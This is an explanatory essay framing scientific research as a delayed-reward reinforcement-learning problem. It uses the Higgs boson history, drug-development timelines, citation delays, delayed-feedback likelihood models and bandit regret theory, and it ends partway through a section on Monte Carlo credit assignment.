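# Delayed rewards and credit assignment in science: from hypothesis to validated result

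## Scientific research as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well things went), and adjusts its behavior to get higher rewards. The reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, with many other actions in between. The system then has to work out how much each action contributed, which researchers call credit assignment.

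Scientific research has a similar structure. Someone proposes an idea, other people spend years testing it, and eventually a result, the verdict, settles as far as possible whether the idea was right or useful. The generator is the person or system that proposes ideas, now often a language model. The executor is whoever or whatever tests them, such as a researcher, a laboratory or a coding agent. Verdicts come late and depend on the executor as well as the idea. How a generator can learn from them is an old question about scientific communities and a newer engineering question about AI systems.

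### A verdict after 48 years

The Higgs boson is a well-documented case of delayed reward. In 1964 Robert Brout and François Englert in Brussels, and independently Peter Higgs in Edinburgh, showed how the particles that carry short-range forces could have mass without spoiling the symmetry on which theories of those forces rest. The journal Physics Letters rejected Higgs's second paper on the subject. Chalmers (2022), in *Higgs10*, repeats a story that an editor thought it "of no obvious relevance to physics". Higgs added a remark predicting a new particle and sent the paper to another journal. By about 1970 the 1964 papers had fewer than 50 citations. On July 4, 2012, two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced that they had found the particle. The 48 years between prediction and discovery are the longest for any elementary particle.

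Evidence accumulated in the meantime. In *An Updated Historical Profile of the Higgs Boson* (2015), Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos recall that particle physicists largely ignored the idea until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman showed that theories of this kind give calculable predictions. Experimenters then confirmed other parts of the wider theory, finding neutral currents (a form of the weak force) in 1973 and the W and Z particles in 1983. According to *Higgs in a box* (2022), a test for the boson itself had to wait for better theory, an accelerator with enough energy, and detectors that could spot the particle. In 1975, Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos wrote the first systematic study of how the boson might show up, but they advised against big experimental searches because nobody knew its mass.

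It is hard to say what feedback a learner should have received during those 48 years, and about which decisions. A learner that relied on citations in 1970 would have dropped the idea. The closing of LEP, CERN's previous collider, is harder to judge. In 2000 LEP reached an energy of 206 GeV, and a few events looked like a Higgs boson with a mass of about 115 GeV (physicists use the same unit for both). CERN shut the machine down at the end of that year, and many people suspected that it had given up the discovery. The mass turned out to be about 125 GeV. LEP would have made the boson together with a Z particle of 91 GeV, so it needed roughly 216 GeV, and Ellis and colleagues point out that reaching such energies would have required substantial extra investment in the 1990s. If a decision kept LEP from finding the particle, it was made years before the shutdown. The 1975 advice, meanwhile,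 looks sensible. The 2012 result therefore made some earlier decisions look better and others look worse.

### The parts of the problem

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates most of the basic terms with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot's *state* is the information it has about its situation, here only whether its battery is high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. The *reward* is the number it receives after each action, one point per can and minus three if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

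The robot tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of all the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A robot with a low battery might keep searching and find two cans, then one, then run out of charge. Its rewards are 2, 1 and −3, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 2 + 0.9 − 2.43 = 0.47. If it recharges first and then finds two cans on each of two searches, the rewards are 0, 2 and 2, and the return is 3.42, so recharging is better even though it earns nothing at the time. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and the robot can estimate it by averaging the returns that followed each visit to that state. A value model is a learned predictor of this kind that forecasts the eventual reward from what is known now.

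Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used games such as chess to pose the problem of how to divide credit for a single win or loss among the vast number of internal decisions that led to it. Dividing the credit equally works only if the decisions hardly depend on one another. Minsky described a program designed to learn to write 64-instruction computer programs by reinforcing the individual instructions that appeared in successful ones. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

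The credit assignment question has changed little since Minsky posed it. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect six later restatements, all essentially the same as his. They also stress that late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell whether an outcome came from luck or good judgment.

### Research in the same terms

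In research, the state is everything known and available at a given moment, including published results, data, instruments and money. Proposing an idea is an early action. Pilot studies, funding decisions, experiments and replications follow, and the reward comes from the verdict on the idea.

Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, built an AI research agent that treats research as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is a stored record of earlier experiments and their results. A language model reads a digest of this record and chooses an action, which is either to stop or to write a work order with an objective, an approach and criteria for success. A separate executor carries out the order and adds its findings to the record. All of its work counts as one step, however long it takes. The reward is any improvement in the best quality score so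 far. This score is an easily computed proxy, and a stricter "gold" evaluation comes only after the agent submits its final result.

The executor is treated as part of the environment under the rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that anything the agent cannot change at will lies outside it. The rule leaves some choice about who the agent is. Chalmers (2022), in *The thrill of the chase*, contrasts the few individuals who made the Higgs prediction with the thousands of people who tested it. CERN's budget was part of the environment for Higgs in 1964, but for the scientific community as a whole, setting it was an action that a learner could evaluate.

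The discount rate γ matters more here than for the robot. If one step is a year, the Higgs boson was detected 48 steps after it was predicted. A reward that far away keeps about 62 percent of its weight with γ = 0.99 but less than 1 percent with γ = 0.9, so a learner with the lower value would have had almost no reason to find out whether the particle existed.

### Four difficulties

The most obvious difficulty is the delay before a hypothesis is confirmed or rejected. If each test takes ten years, a forty-year research program has time for only four rounds of proposing hypotheses and learning from the results, however many it tests in parallel. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) treats slow verification as a bottleneck on data, because the checking process limits how many examples a learner can collect. It treats this as a different problem from sparse rewards, which most algorithms address.

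Testing an idea can take many steps even when the result comes quickly. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. If the only reward comes at the end and the task fails, a wrong move at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct moves after it. A clinical program can instead involve few decisions, with years between them.

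The verdict also combines the idea's merit with the quality of its execution. Merit is the idea's chance of yielding a validated result when someone tests it well, and execution quality is how well a particular test was designed and carried out. If bad tests never succeed, an idea with a merit of 60 percent succeeds 30 percent of the time when tested by someone who runs a good test half the time. An idea with half the merit succeeds just as often when every test is good, so success rates alone cannot separate merit from execution quality. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, list what a contradictory result may indicate: a wrong theory, a measurement error, a departure from the protocol, a hidden confounder or a faulty simulator. Philosophers of science have argued for over a century about how to decide what is at fault.

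A discovery also builds on earlier work. The 1964 papers drew on work by Jeffrey Goldstone and on Yoichiro Nambu's work of 1960, which borrowed from a 1957 theory of superconductors. These were seed ideas for particle physics, valuable mainly for what others later built on them. Several people also discovered the mechanism independently. Besides Higgs and the Brussels pair, a group in London published it in 1964, and two Soviet students worked out a version in 1965 without knowing of the others. The idea would still have appeared if any one of these discoverers had been absent, so a rule that credits people by what would have been lost without them gives each very little. The 2013 Nobel prize went to Englert and Higgs, according to the timeline in the University of Edinburgh's *Higgs Boson*.

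AI systems face the same credit-assignment problem on a small scale. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents in which one may propose an explanation, another may add a useful control, and another may revise the plan. The final assessment of the hypothesis does not show which of these contributions to reinforce.

### The temptation of an interim estimate

An interim estimate is a value model's prediction, used in place of a verdict that has not yet arrived. It is tempting because it eases several of these difficulties at once. A physicist's confidence in the Higgs mechanism ought to have risen in 1971, 1973 and 1983, and a learner could have used each rise decades before 2012. Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to learn from such changes. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) takes a related approach to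 data analysis. Because a final reward gives little guidance over a long analysis, it rewards each turn that makes verifiable progress. Training on a substitute can also work, since Samanta and colleagues trained their agent only on the proxy score and its results on the gold evaluation improved in all four of their test environments.

Minsky thought that hard problems would need local measures of success like these. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives the standard warning. A chess program that earns rewards for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Knowledge about what usually helps belongs, they advise, in the starting policy or the value function. This seems to me*n*

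d the worst of the trouble, because the real reward, when it comes, corrects a wrong value estimate, while nothing corrects a wrong reward.

The Higgs story contains misleading interim signals as well as good ones. Early citation counts understated the work's importance, and the LEP events suggested a mass about 10 GeV too low. The example is also subject to selection bias, since people tell it because it ended well. Most of the little-cited physics papers of 1964 presumably deserved little attention, and physicists would have wasted a great deal of effort if they had pursued all of them for 48 years.

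### What counts as validation

Fields differ in what they accept as validation. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can confirm that every step of a formal proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. In machine learning, the usual test is a better score on a benchmark, a shared test set. This is quick to obtain, but Yang and colleagues warn that a gain may disappear on another split of the data. Laboratory sciences look for replication. The Higgs announcement rested on two experiments, and later measurements of the particle's spin and its interactions with other particles strengthened the identification. In medicine, the milestone is a regulator's approval after clinical trials. Approval concerns benefit and risk in patients, so a drug can be approved even if the original explanation of how it works was wrong.

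These differences determine where it is easy to learn from verdicts. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate in mathematics or program search takes almost no resources, and that systems which generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems open for decades. A biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a method that succeeds in mathematics or program search may have little feedback to learn from in biomedicine.

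### Where the comparison strains

Reinforcement learning does not directly apply to a task if nobody can design a reward signal for it (*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, 2026), and science has no agreed reward. Builders of discovery systems have each chosen their own. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) rewards Bayesian surprise, roughly how far a result shifts prior belief. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model toward ideas with high potential impact. An idea can score high on one measure and low on the other, since a surprising result may interest nobody. Negative results make the choice of reward harder. Showing that an effect does not replicate can save other people years of work, but a system rewarded only for positive findings would get no credit for it.

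Research episodes also rarely repeat, whereas a chess program starts each game from the same position. Zhang explains that cleanly measuring the credit due to one action requires restoring the situation just before it, trying an alternative, and comparing the outcomes. Researchers cannot do this for a past event such as an editor's unfavorable decision in 1964.

The world also changes between episodes. A search for the Higgs boson was unlikely to succeed in 1975 but likely to by 2012, because the accelerators had changed. The formalism can account for this by including the accelerators, and everything else that matters, in the state. But then no state recurs, so a value model can't average over repeat visits and has to generalize from similar cases. Samanta and colleagues found that pretraining on several research environments improved their model's forecasts, which is encouraging. Those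 environments were computational tasks with fixed scoring rules, though, and Yang and colleagues observe that in open-ended research the problem and the validation procedure may themselves change during the work.

### How language models learn from rewards

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models on a large scale around 2022, with rewards from a second model that imitated human preferences. They then turned to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and to agents that act over many turns. A common method is group relative policy optimization, which *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) summarizes. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and a checker scores each one. The algorithm calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation.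 Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on the size of each update. If one of four answers is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the main rival algorithms share the aim of raising the probability of tokens that lead to correct answers.

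Now suppose the four outputs are research ideas. A quick test confirms one, and the other three have no result yet. Statisticians call such pending outcomes censored. If the trainer enters zeros for them, each gets −0.58, the same as if it had been refuted, and the model drifts toward ideas that are quick to test.

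## How long validation takes, and how to learn while results are pending

Counting unfinished ideas as failures does little harm if nearly all ideas are validated or rejected within weeks. In medicine, where researchers have measured this delay most often, it usually lasts decades.

### From drug target to approved drug

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied the 138 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2010 to 2014. For each drug, they counted, year by year, the papers about its target, usually a protein that the drug acts on. The number of papers on a new target typically follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then exponentially, then more slowly again. The team dated the start of research to the point where growth speeds up most, and considered a target established at the point where growth slows most. The method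 worked for the targets of 102 drugs. The median time from the start of research was 25 years to an established target, 28 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to approval. The trials took a median of eight years, so most of the wait came before they began.

The sample contains only successes, so these medians don't measure how often research on a target leads to a drug. They may also be too low. If scientists take up more new targets every year, fewer projects started 40 years ago than 10 years ago, so recent approvals include too many fast projects. With growth of 5 percent a year, projects that take 40 years get less than a quarter of the weight of projects that take 10.

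Estimating a success rate requires starting with the ideas and following them forward. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles, published in six major journals between 1979 and 1983, that announced a promising new treatment or preventive measure. By October 2002, 27 of them had led to a randomized trial and 19 to a favorable one. Five had led to a licensed treatment, but doctors used only one of these widely. A finding with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. Testing went about eight times faster when one of the authors worked in industry. The delay therefore depends partly on who can run the test, although companies presumably also pick the findings they expect to work.

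Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008), quoted at length in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, worked backward from treatments that at least one very highly cited study had declared effective between 1990 and 2004 to the first paper or patent describing each one. The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ran from 14 to 44 years. Later research often contradicted the reported benefits or found them to be smaller. Those treatments had taken a median of 44 years to reach a highly cited study, against 17 years for the rest, so a long delay is not evidence that a good treatment was neglected. Flavonoids, vitamin E and estrogens, for example, had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large survival benefits from them.

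Measured delays are shorter when the milestone is looser. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, followed citations through 20 million biomedical articles to see when a line of work reached a study of humans alone. Only about 20 percent of papers on animals alone had reached such a study, after an average of 10.4 years. For papers on cells and molecules alone, the share was 38 percent and the average was 8.7 years. These shares are probably underestimates, because the citation data covered only some of the articles.

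### Where the 17 years come from

Writers on health policy often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found three sources for the number, which measured different things. The first added up delays from separate studies to cover the whole path from original research to routine use. One of those delays was a range of 6 to 13 years, and including the full range makes the total 17 to 23 years. The second traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of citations and got between 13 and 21 years. The third measured the time from drug discovery to sale. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on such delays but could compare few of them.

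The starting point is especially hard to fix. McNamee and colleagues found that their starting points were on average 12 years earlier than those in a previous study of some of the same drugs, which counted from the publication that identified the target or the lead compound. For ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, they count from 1976, around the time of early genetic linkage studies, although researchers discovered the protein it acts on only in the mid-1980s. Both dates are defensible, since a learner could use the earlier one to judge the decision to do linkage studies and the later one to judge the choice of that protein as a target.

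Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take*, also found no agreement on where to start measuring. They proposed recording the dates of 11 kinds of event, including the funding proposal, the first patient recruited, the main publication, regulatory approval and first routine use, and tried this on seven case studies. Such records would be more useful to a learning system than an overall average, because they show which stage is slow and let the system measure the delay from any decision of interest.

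The delay also depends on the result. Morris and colleagues cite a review in which clinical trials with positive results reached publication in four to five years, while trials with null or negative results took six to eight. A learner that averages only the published results would therefore be too optimistic at first, while counting pending ideas as failures would make it too pessimistic.

### Papers that went unnoticed for decades

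Researchers who study citations call a paper a sleeping beauty if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this for 22 million papers. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year, and added up how far the actual citations fell below the line:

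$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, ℓ_t is the height of the line that year, and t_m is the peak year. A paper whose citations climb steadily to 50 a year scores zero. A paper with no citations until year 10, when it gets 50, scores 225. The highest scores in the data exceed 10,000. Citations rose sharply in 2007 for Hummers and Offeman's 1958 method for making graphitic oxide, and in 2002 for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique.

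Specialists disagree about how common such cases are. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield searched the citation histories of 450,000 articles indexed in 1980 and concluded in *The myth of delayed recognition*, published in The Scientist, that real examples are rare. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) says that Ke and colleagues found ten times as many as Glänzel and Garfield had suggested. Much of the disagreement is about where to set the cutoff, since Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers.

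The chance that a neglected paper recovers is the more useful number for a learner. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, counted about 1,036,000 physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year in their first ten years. Only 389 of them, or one in 2,700, averaged at least five a year over the next ten. A rule of dropping papers after ten years with so few citations would almost always have been right. However, more than half of the late successes were application-oriented, so some delayed innovations may be among them.

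Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether a result is correct. Pearson's mathematics was as correct in 1901 as in 2002, but more people had a use for it by 2002. Ke and colleagues found that for about 80 percent of their top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields.

### Fast verdicts and growing backlogs

Some mathematical results can now be validated very quickly. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later, and OpenAI published both that month in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". Validation took one day counted from the proof, or 35 years counted from the conjecture, so the choice of starting point matters here too.

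In laboratory science, generating ideas faster can lengthen the wait for validation. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44 percent had seen their main bottleneck move toward later stages such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have drawn too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so the backlogs may contain many plausible but incremental ideas.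 Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for science policy.

A backlog lengthens the wait before an idea is tested. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 ideas a year and has 60 waiting. If it tests them in the order they arrived, a new idea waits three years. If AI raises the number of new ideas from 20 to 30 a year and testing capacity stays the same, after five years 110 ideas are waiting and a new one waits five and a half years. Real laboratories instead start with the ideas that look cheap to test or promising, so an idea's wait partly reflects what people thought of it before the test.

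### How a short window distorts rankings

Delay matters more when good ideas wait longer for recognition than bad ones. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tested for this in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, using citations to measure the success of research articles from 2001. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. Their VoxEU summary, *Bias against novelty in science*, reports that among 1,056,936 papers, the most novel 1 percent in each field had 40 percent higher odds than non-novel papers of being among the most cited 1 percent after 14 years. When citations were counted over less than three years, the most novel papers were less likely than non-novel ones to be in that top 1 percent. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and kept growing, while moderately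 novel papers needed at least nine years to show one. Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) found that novel papers also took longer to get from submission to acceptance.

A worked example shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose that tests eventually validate 20 percent of the ideas in class A, after a mean delay of 10 years, and 30 percent of those in class B, after a mean delay of 25 years. Suppose also that the delays are exponential, meaning that an idea which is going to succeed has the same chance of doing so in every year it is still waiting. The share validated by age t is then

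$$p\,(1 - e^{-t/\mu})$$

where p is the eventual success rate and μ the mean delay. After five years class A shows 7.9 percent and class B 5.4 percent. Class B has the better ideas but overtakes only after about 23 years.

In practice the bias lasts even longer, because a training set would normally mix old ideas with new ones, most of which have had little time to succeed. If both classes produce ideas at a steady rate and the learner compares their overall success rates, class B's rate is higher only when the records reach back about 40 years.

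The medical data on refuted treatments show that ideas that take longer to validate aren't always better. A learner therefore has to estimate success rates and delays separately for each kind of idea, rather than add a bonus for slowness.

### Estimating success and delay together

*Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) developed a way to learn while results are pending. An advertising company wants to know how likely a person who clicks on an ad is to buy something, but the purchase may come days after the click. Counting a click as a failure because it has not yet led to a purchase makes recent ads look worse than they are, while waiting for all the late purchases makes the model out of date.

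Chapelle's solution uses two models, which carry over directly to research ideas. The first gives p(x), the chance that an idea with features x will eventually succeed. The second gives F(t), the chance that an idea which is going to succeed has done so by age t, and f(d) is the corresponding probability density at a delay of d. An idea that succeeded after d years contributes

$$p(x)\,f(d)$$

to the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. An idea that is still pending at age t either will never succeed, with probability 1 − p(x), or will succeed later, with probability p(x)(1 − F(t)). The two add up to

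$$1 - p(x)\,F(t)$$

Training adjusts both models to maximize the product of all these terms. An idea that has been pending for one year hardly affects the estimate of p, because F(1) is small. If most successes take less than 40 years, an idea that has been pending that long counts almost as a failure.

When F is already known, dividing the observed success rate by the share of eventual successes expected so far corrects for the delay. Out of 1,000 ideas in each class, about 79 from class A and 54 from class B succeed within five years. By then, 39.3 percent of class A's eventual successes and 18.1 percent of class B's should have arrived, so dividing 7.9 percent by 0.393 and 5.4 percent by 0.181 gives the true rates of about 20 and 30 percent. The division also magnifies chance variation. The standard error is about 2 percentage points for class A and 4 for class B. With only 100 ideas in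 each class, it rises to about 7 and 13 points, too large to tell which class is better.

The same model gives the chance that a pending idea will still succeed:

| Years since proposal | Class A validated so far | Class B validated so far | Chance left for a pending A idea | Chance left for a pending B idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9% | 5.4% | 13% | 26% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 9.9% | 8% | 22% |
| 23 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 2% | 15% |
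| 40 | 19.6% | 23.9% | 0.5% | 8% |

A trainer could use the values in the last two columns as rewards for pending ideas instead of zeros. These are crude interim estimates, and a value model that uses each idea's content can improve on them.

In science, unlike in advertising, failures are sometimes reported. An explicit refutation after d years contributes (1 − p(x))g(d), where g describes the delays of refutations, and the term for pending ideas changes to p(x)(1 − F(t)) + (1 − p(x))(1 − G(t)), where G(t) is the share of refutations that have arrived by age t. This helps a good deal where researchers publish their failures, but where most failures go unpublished, G hardly rises and the learner must again infer failure from the lack of any result.

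### When success and delay cannot be told apart

The method works poorly when the data cover only the early part of the delay. Suppose class B's ideas succeed 30 percent of the time after a mean of 25 years, and a hypothetical class's ideas succeed 60 percent of the time after a mean of 50 years. After five years, 5.4 percent of the ideas in class B and 5.7 percent of those in the hypothetical class have succeeded. With 1,000 ideas in each class, that is 54 successes against 57, and such counts vary by about 7 through chance alone. Early data determine only the ratio of the success rate to the mean delay, which is the same for both classes. After 25 years the figures are 19 and 24 percent, which a large sample can distinguish.

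This example assumes exponential delays. Without some such assumption, we could double p and halve F over the observed period without changing any prediction for that period, because the extra successes would come later. Only a long flat stretch at the end of the curve shows that few successes are left to come. Chapelle's employer, the advertising company Criteo, was guaranteed a flat stretch because it credited an ad only with purchases made in the 30 days after the click. Research has no such cutoff, and Ke and colleagues found many papers that became influential more than 50 years after publication.

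Researchers can estimate F from older ideas of the same kind, provided that testing has not become faster or slower since. Funders could also choose some ideas by lottery and test them immediately. The results would show the success rate without the bias from testing the most promising ideas first, though a trial that needs ten years of follow-up would still take as long.

### What delay costs a learner

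A branch of learning theory measures the cost of delay in general. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. A generator choosing among research directions faces a problem of this sort. Its regret is the difference between what the best single option would have earned and what the learner earned:

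$$R_n = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a_t)$$

where r_t(a) is the reward of option a in round t and a_t is the option chosen.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on whether the world is stable. In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so a late result is as informative as a prompt one and the learner just starts learning later. Delay adds an amount to regret that grows with the largest number of results outstanding at any one time. In an adversarial problem, rewards may change in any way, as if an opponent were choosing them, and delay multiplies regret. In a bad case, the rewards stay the same for exactly as long as the delay and then change, so each batch of results arrives just after it stops being useful.

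Their method for the adversarial case runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy makes a choice and then sits idle until its result arrives, while other copies make the choices in between. If up to G results are outstanding, the method needs G + 1 copies, and each learns from only a fraction of the data. If the ordinary algorithm has regret f(n) after n rounds, the combination has regret of at most

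$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right)$$

For many algorithms f(n) grows like the square root of n, and delay then multiplies regret in an adversarial world by the square root of G + 1. If a research program always has 120 ideas awaiting verdicts, then, ignoring constant factors, its regret after 1,200 ideas would be about 35 without delay, 155 with delay in a stable world, and 381 with delay in an adversarial one. After 12,000 ideas, the same three figures would be about 110, 230 and 1,205. Delay's share of total regret therefore shrinks over time in the stable world but stays constant in the adversarial one.

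*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extended the adversarial result to tasks with many steps. When the learner eventually sees the losses of all its options, regret grows like √(K + D), where K is the number of episodes and D is the sum of all the delays. If every result is d episodes late, D equals dK and the delay again multiplies regret, by √(1 + d). If only a few results are late, the delays add little regret.

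*Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) describes a further improvement, which is to skip the rounds with the longest delays. If the first result arrives only at the end and all the others arrive promptly, the learner loses at most one round's reward by skipping the first. This works because no single round can be worth very much. Research rewards are much more uneven, so a learner that skips its slowest results can lose a very valuable one, such as the discovery of the Higgs boson.

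Learning from a few large batches of results can come close to learning from each result as it arrives. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options and sees results only at the end of each batch, as in a series of clinical trials. With 10,000 choices and no limit on the number of batches, the worst-case regret is on the order of 100, again leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. It is about 460 with two batches, 190 with three and 140 with four. Each batch has to be larger than the one before. In the three-batch plan, the first batch ends after about 190 choices and the second after about 2,700. For the remaining choices, the learner uses the option that looks better.

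This is fairly good news for a forty-year program with only four rounds of learning. Four rounds may be nearly enough if the program can run many tests in parallel and the options stay the same. But generators keep producing new options, and when one first appears in the third round, only one round is left to test it.

### Fields that change and generators that retire

Conditions in research probably don't stay stable. McNamee and colleagues cite earlier work on gene therapies and monoclonal antibodies, in which every attempt that companies began early in the technology's growth failed, and the successful programs reached clinical trials only as the technology approached maturity. In their own sample, no drug won approval before its target was established, and drugs that entered trials before that point spent 11.5 years in trials, compared with 8.5 years for the others. They caution that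 this does not prove that immaturity causes failure. If it does, a learner that gave up on gene therapy after the early failures drew a conclusion that was correct at the time but no longer held in the next decade.

The adversarial theory allows for change, but it compares the learner with the best single option over the whole period, so a learner with no regret can still do badly if the best option changes halfway through. The multiplicative result for the adversarial case also assumes that delays don't depend on the learner's choices, but the citation data suggest that choosing novel ideas lengthens them.

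The theory also assumes that the learner is still there when the results come in. Robert Brout, who helped propose the mechanism that predicts the Higgs boson, died in 2011, a year before CERN announced the particle's discovery. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so a model that proposes a drug today will almost certainly be out of use before the trials end, and developers will only be able to use the results to train its successors.

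A model can learn from a predecessor's ideas, but this is harder than learning from its own. Common training methods for language models assume that the outputs came from the model being trained or a very similar one. Data from a different model need reweighting by how likely the old and new models were to propose each idea, and reweighting provides no information about ideas the old model never proposed. The successor's training data may also include papers that report how the ideas turned out. It could then learn to recognize the successful ideas without learning to judge them from what people knew at the time.

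Someone therefore has to keep good records. Zitnik envisions AI systems that maintain a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. To be useful to a successor decades later, the record would also need the date of the proposal, the evidence available then, the alternatives the generator rejected and, if possible, the probability it assigned to each. Universities and journals preserve some of this for human scientists, but rarely the rejected alternatives.

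### How long to be patient

Philosophers of science argued about a form of this problem in the 1970s. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programs instead of single hypotheses. Supporters of a program refuse to give up its hard core of assumptions, but they adjust its auxiliary assumptions when a prediction fails. Lakatos called a program progressive if these adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away unfavorable results afterward.

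Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young research programs, which may need decades to produce a success. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to contradict Prout for a century, until scientists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes with different weights.

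Paul Feyerabend, in *Against Method* (1975), objected that a standard like this has no force without a time limit. A degenerating program may always recover, so nobody can call its supporters irrational for staying with it. Setting a limit doesn't help, because if it was reasonable to wait 30 years, it is hard to see why waiting 31 would be unreasonable. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program while admitting its poor record, but thought that journals could still refuse its papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. Feyerabend replied that if staying is rational, the standard gives them no grounds to refuse.

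Treating pending ideas statistically answers part of this objection, because it needs no time limit. In the table above, the chance that a pending idea in class A will succeed falls gradually, from 13 percent after 5 years to 2 percent after 23. A funder can stop paying when that chance no longer justifies the cost, without declaring the idea refuted. But the funder has to know how long successes usually take, and supporters of a failing program can always say that theirs will take longer. If they claim a mean delay of 500 years, 40 years without a result lower an initial 30 percent chance only to 28 percent. To rule anything out, a funder has to get supporters to commit to an expected delay at the start, and check it against how long earlier ideas of the same kind took.

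## Passing credit back through the steps of a research project

A verdict applies to a whole project, but researchers make their choices one step at a time. The main reinforcement learning algorithms divide the credit among those steps in very different ways.

Suppose a researcher proposes that blocking a certain enzyme slows a disease. Judging by similar ideas, the chance of a validated result is 5 percent. A pilot study in cells looks promising and raises the estimate to 15 percent. A second laboratory then attempts a hurried replication, changes the protocol halfway and gets a muddled result, which lowers the estimate to 10 percent. A controlled experiment in mice goes well and raises it to 45 percent. Finally, a large confirmatory study succeeds. The project earns a reward of 1 at that point and nothing before, with no discounting. Assume for now that the value model producing these estimates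 is accurate.

### Monte Carlo credit

Monte Carlo methods wait until the final outcome is known, then credit every step with that outcome minus a baseline, usually the average outcome of similar projects. With a baseline of 0.05, each step of the enzyme project gets 1 − 0.05 = +0.95, including the muddled replication, which didn't help the project. If the confirmatory study had failed, each step would have got −0.05, including the excellent controlled experiment. Group relative policy optimization assigns credit this way.

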